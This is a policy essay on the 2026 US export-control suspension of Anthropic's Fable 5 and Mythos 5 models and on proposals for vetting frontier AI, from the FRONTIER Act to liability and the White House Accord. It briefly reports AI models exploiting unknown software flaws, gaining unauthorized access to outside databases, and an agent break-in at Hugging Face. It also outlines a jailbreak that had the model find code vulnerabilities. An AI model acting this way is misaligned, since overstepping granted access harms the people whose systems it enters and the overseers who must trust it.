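Three days later, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., requiring a license before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone,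 according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The letter stretched export law in two ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still considers the legal theory plausible, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

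### Anthropic's account and the government's

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

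David Sacks, giving the administration's side, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, by Sacks's account, Amodei refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as calling the result the "operability of a cyber weapon." A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

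But the government's stated reasons varied. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate worry about who had already used Mythos. A better filter could address the first complaint, about the jailbreak, but suspected Chinese access would call for closer checks on customers. Anthropic could not know which remedy would satisfy the government without knowing the reason for the restrictions.

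In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said CAISI is the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments, and acknowledged that the letter had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law didn't require.

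Other reports seem to conflict with that account. Sexton writes that the officials who acted on the warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and that the order did not come from a systematic evaluation. Anthropic later said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong" (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*). If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the Secretary had judged inadequate. Strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, so this doesn't prove the order was wrong, but outsiders can't tell whether it was without a published assessment.

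### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The letter mentioned, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

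Sexton slightly overstates the problem in complaining that the administration never explained why it lifted the restrictions, because Lutnick's letter named some commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. The department also reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. But none of the commitments is a test result or a threshold, so another developer could not learn from them what its own model must do to pass.

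On 26 June, without waiting for an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. It adds that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

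Kessler's testimony to Congress strongly suggested that the system was not fully voluntary. When asked what would make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

The evidence that the government singled out Anthropic is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with the company, and Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. In August a federal judge struck down a Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic for violating the company's constitutional rights, but that ruling concerned a different action. The GPT-5.6 delay suggests that officials were worried about the hacking abilities of more than one company's models. OpenAI also agreed to the government's request, while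 Anthropic, according to Sacks, refused.

The evidence is inconclusive, and the process made the question almost impossible to settle. In September Lutnick explained why the administration trusted Anthropic again: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). He was describing the company's cooperation, from which customers can learn little about whether its models had become safer.

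### Why both camps cite the case

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks a government agency with the power to vet models would invite capture, favoritism and legal uncertainty. But he argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the informal system might be worse. A formal agency at least works within limits set by Congress, gives public reasons and hears appeals, while Anthropic had to negotiate privately over unpublished standards. He therefore asks Congress for a "statutorily bound regime" that covers only significant risks.

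Sexton, at the center-left think tank Third Way, concludes from the same events that vetting must be mandatory. He argues that the executive branch already has a veto over releases and that Congress should replace it with a predictable one based on evidence.

Sexton and Londoño both want a statute with known criteria, and they differ mainly on whether a model can be released by default. Under Sexton's plan, a model could not be released until somebody had judged it safe. Londoño calls drug-style pre-approval "deeply flawed," so he would presumably allow a release unless the government could show a serious danger. The default matters most when the evidence is unclear, which will be often because current tests are limited.

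Other critics, including three who wrote in May while the White House was still considering a review process, object to government approval in any form. Castro (2026) argued in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that once companies need permission to release a model, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones." He asked readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could also hold up the company's commercial products. The government held up Anthropic's commercial products within weeks.

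This is a good prediction, but it weakens the case for Castro's remedy. He and Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, wanted CAISI to keep testing models by agreement with developers. Voluntary testing was already in place when the government restricted Fable 5. Rejecting a mandate would have left Lutnick with the same export powers, so a law that limits those powers could reduce political control even if it also requires testing.

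Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that officials could judge models competently at all. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), he contrasts a drug, whose chemistry is fixed and whose risks researchers can measure, with a language model, which can respond in unforeseen ways to a nearly infinite range of inputs. He also points out that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos and held the model back without a government order. This shows that a developer can act responsibly on its own, but it is weak evidence that others will.

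Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a more practical objection, quoted by Encode. She argues that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would not reduce those risks. Such barriers would also lengthen the time in which a company has an advanced model that independent experts can't examine. This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against a check that applies only at release, because the Act's assessments and emergency orders also cover internal use.

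### The free-speech objection

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get government permission before they publish. Castro considers AI models closer to software, publishing or speech than to drugs, and notes that the law usually deals with defamation and fraud after publication. The Cato Institute goes further and argues that AI tools are speech because they express their developers' choices and help users express themselves.

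Judges may not accept this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Even if a higher court disagreed, it would probably treat a restriction on working attack code differently from one on political opinions.

The fear is that safety restrictions will turn into political ones. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) uses the example of China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators came to withhold approval until models reflected "core socialist values." Loesel worries that a US agency might start by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and end by telling a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X."

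China is an imperfect example of this drift, because its 2023 rules for generative AI required providers to uphold those values from the start. A US agency would also face courts willing to enforce the First Amendment. But the administration has already shown an interest in the content of models' output. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, one of three described in Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The order applies to models that federal agencies buy, so a company can avoid it by giving up those sales, but would find it harder to refuse an official who controlled its release date. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, though it gives no example of this happening.

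A narrow definition of harm in a bill limits the risk of political control. The FRONTIER Act covers only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, through weapons, unsupervised crimes by a model, or loss of control. An official would struggle to argue that a chatbot's opinions on immigration fit that definition. S. 2938 refers to economic competition and healthy labor markets, which gives officials much more discretion.

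A narrow definition doesn't stop developers from censoring models on their own. The Cato Institute, discussing the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, warns that high penalties and aggressive auditors could lead developers to block lawful speech for fear of breaking the rules. A model might refuse a biology student's ordinary questions about viruses, for example. Cato suggests requiring standards to be content-neutral and limited to listed catastrophic harms. "Viewpoint-neutral" might be more workable than "content-neutral", since testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires looking at what it says about pathogens. Explicitly banning evaluators from judging a model by its political views would not weaken the testing program.

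### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill gives the power to stop a model to the Secretary of Commerce, the same official who signed the letters to Anthropic. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text sets out the procedure:

- **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a "preliminary determination" that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, without any technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary states in writing that the danger is too imminent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
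- **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
- **Final order.** This requires a written finding with the facts and main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.
- **Court review.** A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary or unlawful.

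Every order must describe the source of the danger, state the criteria for lifting the restriction, and identify any corrective action that would be enough. Congress gets a copy of the order within three days. The Secretary must lift the order once the criteria are met, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks for it to be lifted. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

The role of technical experts is the weakest part of the process. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding." The Secretary can therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing such methods. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can act without that official's agreement. Sexton criticizes the bill for leaving the decision open to political influence in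 this way.

Requiring the Under Secretary's agreement would help less than it seems, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. A better rule would require career scientists at CAISI to write an assessment, and require the Secretary to publish it, with sensitive details removed, and explain any disagreement with it. The Secretary could still overrule the scientists, but would have to do so publicly.

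Courts also cannot review a provisional order before a final order replaces it. The only exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority or structure under the act, violates the Constitution. A company claiming that an order punished it for criticizing the government might not fit that exception, although judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring courts from hearing constitutional claims.

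If a court treated a model as speech, the delay could also be a legal problem for the bill. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state film censor to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The Court has not applied these requirements to permit rules unrelated to content, so the outcome would depend largely on whether judges thought an order targeted the content of a model's output.

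### Fable 5 under the FRONTIER Act

If the act had been in force on 12 June, Lutnick would have had to explain in his letter whether the danger came from the jailbreak, diversion to foreign militaries or something else, and how Anthropic could get the restriction lifted. The order could also have covered only certain users or means of access, though one limited to foreign nationals would still have left Anthropic with the problem of identifying them.

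Lutnick would also have had to claim that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A few minor, known software flaws fall far short of that, while a usable cyber weapon might qualify, so the two sides would at least have been arguing about the same question. Anthropic's point that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws might have helped less than expected, because the bill excludes publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk, but not if the only other source is another AI model. But another part of the bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available," so lawyers could argue either way.

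The bill's deadlines are less encouraging. The export controls lasted 18 days and a provisional order can last 45, so Lutnick could have imposed the whole suspension through a provisional order, which the bill doesn't require him to publish. If Anthropic had requested a hearing at once, the ruling would have been due by 12 July, twelve days after the controls ended. A request to lift the order, filed on 13 June, would have brought an answer by 27 June. Congress would have had the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June, but the Anthropic customer that sued could not have pursued its claim that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory authority.

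A future Secretary might also avoid section 8. The bill makes section 8 the only route for federal restrictions based "in whole or in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A Secretary could use export law again and insist that the order was based on diversion. Congress could prevent this by applying section 8 to any order that effectively takes a model off the domestic market, while exempting ordinary export controls on particular countries and buyers.

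### Earlier and stricter court review

Anthropic's June framework offers three optional limits on officials, which a legislature can combine. The legislature could restrict the agency to acting on the four listed violations described earlier, and could require it to sue for any remedy. It could also require the agency to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, and bar it from favoring or penalizing a developer for reasons unrelated to the developer's evaluation record or its models' dangerous capabilities.

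If the agency could have acted only on listed violations, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. A warning from Amazon is not on the list, so the agency would have had to wait until Anthropic or its independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Waiting would have been correct if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but if Sacks was right, the agency would have known about a cyber weapon and been unable to act. The limit protects developers from arbitrary officials, but that does not seem worth making the government depend on the developer and an evaluator the developer may have chosen.

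The other two limits have smaller drawbacks. If the agency had been required to sue, a judge would have seen the evidence. For imminent catastrophes, the framework allows temporary measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. The equal-treatment rule would have forced the agency to explain why it restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5. The agency might have responded with test results showing that Fable 5 was more dangerous, or by restricting both models. However, the rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of the tests used to determine which models are equivalent.

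Under the blueprint in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit that the blueprint doesn't specify. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

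This design would have let Lutnick act against Fable 5 on Friday evening and required the government to file in court by Monday evening. It seems the best of these designs because it allows a fast response to a real threat but makes secret or personal reasons hard to sustain. Judges would need technical advisers, and they would need closed sessions because a public hearing on a jailbreak could teach others to use it.

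| | What happened | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's options combined | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | One of four listed violations | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Technical evidence needed at first | None specified in the letter | None for a provisional order | A finding by the developer or its evaluator, if the ground is risk | Enough to persuade a court after 72 hours |
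| When a court reviews it | Only if someone sues | After a final order | Before any remedy, except in an imminent catastrophe | After the government petitions, within 72 hours |
| Likely result for Fable 5 | Controls for 18 days | Possibly the same, with clearer terms | Stays online | Offline for the weekend, then depends on the evidence |

### Requests that never become orders

None of these procedures would have helped OpenAI, which delayed GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. The FRONTIER Act makes unauthorized restrictions unenforceable and lets a developer sue over them, but officials don't need to enforce a request if the company complies. A company is also unlikely to sue officials who will review its next model.

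Disclosure is probably the best remedy for informal pressure. The Cato Institute suggests requiring officials to publish their communications with AI companies about protected expression, with exceptions for classified and private information. It notes that Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act to deal with such pressure. A testing law could similarly require officials to report any request that a developer delay, restrict or change a frontier model to Congress within a few days, and to publish a summary. The public would then know what the government asked of OpenAI before clearing GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and whether any request concerned something other than hacking.

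## How the alternatives fare against the same objections

Most critics of mandatory testing favor an alternative. David Sacks prefers product liability, others want voluntary tests, published safety reports or benchmarks from private firms, and the White House has settled for written promises. If an alternative gives as much false assurance as a mandate, false assurance is no reason to prefer it to a mandate. The same goes for the burden on small firms, the effect on open releases and the risk of political control.

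### Product liability

Product liability makes a company pay for injuries caused by defects in its products. In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop demanding an approval process that supersedes product liability. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline them, Constantin reports. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said "I think this is becoming a panic" about fears that AI could harm people.

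Liability has advantages over mandatory testing. No official issues a pass, so a company can't cite one in its marketing. Judges and juries decide cases on evidence that both sides can challenge, which makes it hard for a Commerce Secretary to use a lawsuit to punish a company. A startup also pays nothing until somebody sues it. But Congress doesn't have to reject testing to get these benefits, since the FRONTIER Act leaves lawsuits against developers in place.

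Liability claims would be hard to prove. If criminals used a chatbot to plan an attack on a water system, the victims would have to prove which model the criminals used, that it gave them help they needed, and that a safer design would have refused. The developer holds much of that evidence and would argue that the criminals caused the harm. US courts also haven't settled whether software counts as a product, and product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, which could be most of the damage from a large cyberattack.

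The European Union has dealt with some of this. From 9 December 2026, its strict liability rules cover standalone software, so a victim doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The EU added strict liability to the AI Act's evaluation powers rather than replacing them, although Constantin presents it as the choice Sacks recommends. Only individuals can claim under the new rules, so a business that loses money to an AI-assisted attack has to rely on other law.

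Lawsuits also move much more slowly than developers replace their models. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son that February. In May 2025 the judge let product liability claims over the app's design go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, nearly two years after the death, before any jury had decided whether the product was defective.

Some harms are too large for the company responsible to pay for. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims, and the trust set up for victims has paid only about 70% of the value of approved claims. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent harms above that amount.

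Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which makes it worth $100 million to the public. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company of that size could pay the full $100 billion in damages, so it would expect to save $100 million and should buy the precaution. A startup worth $2 billion could lose only what it has, so it would expect to save $2 million and would skip the precaution. Liability is therefore easier on small firms partly because it deters them less. Some catastrophes would exceed what even the largest companies could pay. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would cost about nine times OpenAI's reported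 valuation.

Open-weight models make all of this harder. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that someone substantially changed the product after it left the factory, and a person who removes a model's refusals has arguably done that. If courts rejected this defense, developers who earn nothing from releasing their models might stop releasing them. The European rules exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects hobbyists and universities but weakens the claims of anyone their models harm. A court judgment cannot recall released weights in either case.

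### Voluntary testing before release

In May 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* proposed a voluntary testing period as an alternative to the review system that the White House was considering. Labs could share a model with CAISI if it had materially new abilities. The head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could then fund an effort to help governments and companies prepare their defenses. This makes a test useful even if it doesn't delay the model's release, because a utility that learns of a new hacking ability in time can repair its systems.

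Voluntary agreements can also give testers more access than the federal bills guarantee. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in the spring to provide models with limited or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024. A group from several agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments, tests the models. A company may be more willing to provide such a model to a tester that can't fine it.

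But the company can also decline to submit the model, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Suppose a mandate with shallow access catches 50% of dangerous models, and a voluntary program with deeper access catches 70% of those submitted. The voluntary program does better only if developers submit more than about 71% of dangerous models (0.5 / 0.7). If they submit 80%, it catches 56% of all dangerous models; if they submit 60%, it catches only 42%. Nobody knows the real figures, but because there are only a few frontier companies, one refusal could push the share submitted below the threshold.

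A pass on a voluntary test is no more reliable than a pass on a mandatory test of equal depth, and voluntary testing gives the developer more control over what outsiders learn. The administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with the companies or which benchmarks the testers would use. The Foundation itself suggests that voluntary tests might "subvert more onerous, formal requirements." That gives labs a good reason to take part, but also a reason to prefer tests that look reassuring.

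The burden on small firms is light, since they can decline testing. Those that want a test to win customers may have to wait, because CAISI has little money and will probably test the largest models first. CAISI can test any open-weight model after publication, but it needs the developer's consent to test one beforehand.

Voluntary testing fares worst on the objection about political control. The Foundation thought it was unclear what legal authority would let the president make vetting compulsory. Within six weeks, the Commerce Department used export law to force the withdrawal of Fable 5, a model the government had reportedly helped test. No statute governed the testing, so none specified what requirements a tested model had to meet to stay on the market.

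### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have mostly chosen to make developers publish how they manage risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior. It favors collecting information and writing rules around demonstrated risks over requiring approval before release.

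California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's RAISE Act, so nearly all the experience so far comes from California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report, or less if someone is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), while New York allows 72 hours.

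The laws differ most on outside checks. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer only to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, while Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit. Legislators in both California and New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluation before their bills became law. Because it requires an audit, the Illinois law is closer to a testing mandate than to an alternative, and it will raise the same questions about who chooses and pays the auditors.

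*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, is the main published assessment of California's first year. It describes a year in which previously hypothetical risks were documented, including models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. The report treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and calls it a "critical first step." It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so the contributors were well informed but not entirely independent.

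None of this shows whether the law made any model safer. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The count may also be low for reasons unrelated to safety. Under SB 53, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the threshold for a catastrophe is as high as the FRONTIER Act's: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would count only if it also deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk, so the law might well not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

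Researchers also disagree about whether California can verify companies' claims. The Carnegie report says the state's approach empowers government bodies to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do so, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These descriptions can both be accurate, because the attorney general can sue a company for making a false statement or ignoring its own framework, but no official is required to look for such violations. This makes whistleblowers very important, and CSIS notes that RAISE, unlike SB 53, does not protect them.

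The risk of false assurance is smaller than with an official test because readers know that the company wrote the report. Some risk remains because a legally required report sounds more trustworthy than a blog post. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough." Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment.

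These laws pose less risk to small firms. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy compliance costs and exposed trade secrets, but SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Who Regulates AI* that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for startups to keep pace with larger companies. That worry is fair for state AI laws in general but weaker here, because few startups reach the threshold. All three laws also let developers meet some duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

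SB 53 does little to discourage open releases. A developer above the compute threshold has to publish a transparency report with the model, but can release the weights whatever the report contains. This also leaves little room for political control, since a politically motivated attorney general could sue over a company's documents but could not keep its model off the market.

Legislators also made concessions to get these laws passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the main state bills of mid-2025 all departed from the developer liability that had made SB 1047 so controversial. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that the final version traded away safety and liability provisions. An injured person can still sue under ordinary law, and might use a company's published framework as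 evidence, but only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

### Tests developed by the market

Andrew Ng's newsletter would let the market develop a standard set of tests, and there is a good precedent. Fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, and shops and builders came to look for its mark. The insurers had to pay when a building burned down, so they wanted to know which products were dangerous.

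AI benchmarks lack that discipline. Developers choose which scores to advertise, and some have gamed the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes the best score will look better than it is, partly through luck. A government test could have the same problem if the law let developers retake it in private.

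Customers also pay for tests of what matters to them. A hospital wants to know how often a model gets a drug dose wrong, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus. So the market will probably produce good tests of reliability and too few tests of the catastrophic risks that most of the bills address.

This approach places little burden on open models, since anyone can test published weights without permission, though usually only after release. Small firms have no legal obligations under it. But if large customers required an expensive private certificate, a startup would face the same cost as under a mandate, with no exemption to claim. Officials do not directly control private tests, although they could require one in their purchasing rules.

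### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Basu describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding." The companies agreed to have auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from breaking into other systems, according to Reuters in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

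Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, one of the companies in the Accord, pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text, according to reports cited in Stan (2026), *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Gold (2026), *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, attributes the account of the dinner to a source familiar with the matter. If companies writing their own rules is regulatory capture, the Accord is a clearer case than any of the bills. It doesn't burden smaller rivals directly, because it binds only signatories, but customers might still prefer a signatory to a startup that wasn't invited to sign.

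Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign the Accord. Foreign developers are also outside the Accord, including the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Its reported terms contain no special rule for open releases.

In December the signatories agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract. The White House wrote that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by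 the end of January, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under that wording, a company could miss the January date without clearly breaking its commitment.

The Accord has no penalty for a breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, but this tends to be slow. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the case ended in an order without a fine. The $5 billion penalty came only in 2019, after Facebook had violated the order. Anyone suing over the Accord would first have to show that its promises were specific enough to break.

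Earlier promises to the White House produced uneven results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their pledges to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was about 50%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the public had no way to tell.

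The Accord is also open to political influence. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead the task force that oversees it, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The FTC chairman therefore negotiates companies' safety promises while running the agency that could sue them for breaking those promises. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to the Reuters story. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI got anything in return, but it adds to the suspicion of favoritism, and the Accord has no published criteria that outsiders could use to check whether companies are treated equally.

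The Accord's defenders can fairly say that it moved faster than Congress. Within months of a series of alarming incidents, six companies promised outside audits, while the federal bills are about to lapse. The text also mentions future "laws or regulations." Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start," whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress takes Sacks's view and does nothing more, the Accord will have produced false assurance on a large scale.

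### Combining testing with liability

Testing and liability complement each other. An assessor's report can give injured people the evidence they need in court, and the risk of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to follow the assessor's advice.

Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a developer could remove it for $50 million. Without inside evidence, the victims would win one lawsuit in five, so the developer's expected bill is $20 million (1% × 20% × $10 billion) and it leaves the flaw alone. With a dated warning from an assessor, they would win four in five, so the expected bill rises to $80 million and fixing the flaw becomes cheaper. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on them. A warning raises the expected cost of leaving a flaw in place, even if no agency can block the model.

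This works much better with mandatory tests than with voluntary ones. Developers have a reason to refuse a voluntary test if a plaintiff might later read the result, so strong liability could shrink a voluntary program. Companies would then ask for legal protection in return for taking part, which is how safe harbors come about. If testing were mandatory, they couldn't make their participation conditional on that protection.

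Liability could also improve market tests. If developers had to carry insurance against catastrophic harm, insurers would want tests of the dangers that ordinary customers ignore. US nuclear reactor operators are in a similar position. They undergo federal inspection, and they must also buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together cover about $16 billion per accident. The law caps their liability at roughly that amount, however, and insurance for AI developers would still not cover the cost of a pandemic. Premiums would also be a heavy burden on small developers unless the required coverage rose with company size.

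Disclosure laws and testing are easier to combine. A published framework gives an assessor specific claims to check, and an assessor with access to the company's records provides the verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation says SB 53 lacks. Illinois has already put both in one law.

Open releases are the exception. Lawsuits, published reports and private tests can all make a developer more careful, but only a required check guarantees that someone outside the company has examined the model before the weights become public.

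| Alternative | False assurance | Small firms | Open releases | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | No pass to advertise, but settlements reveal little | No cost until someone sues; weak deterrent for firms with few assets | Users' changes may excuse the developer; courts can't recall weights | Low, because courts decide |
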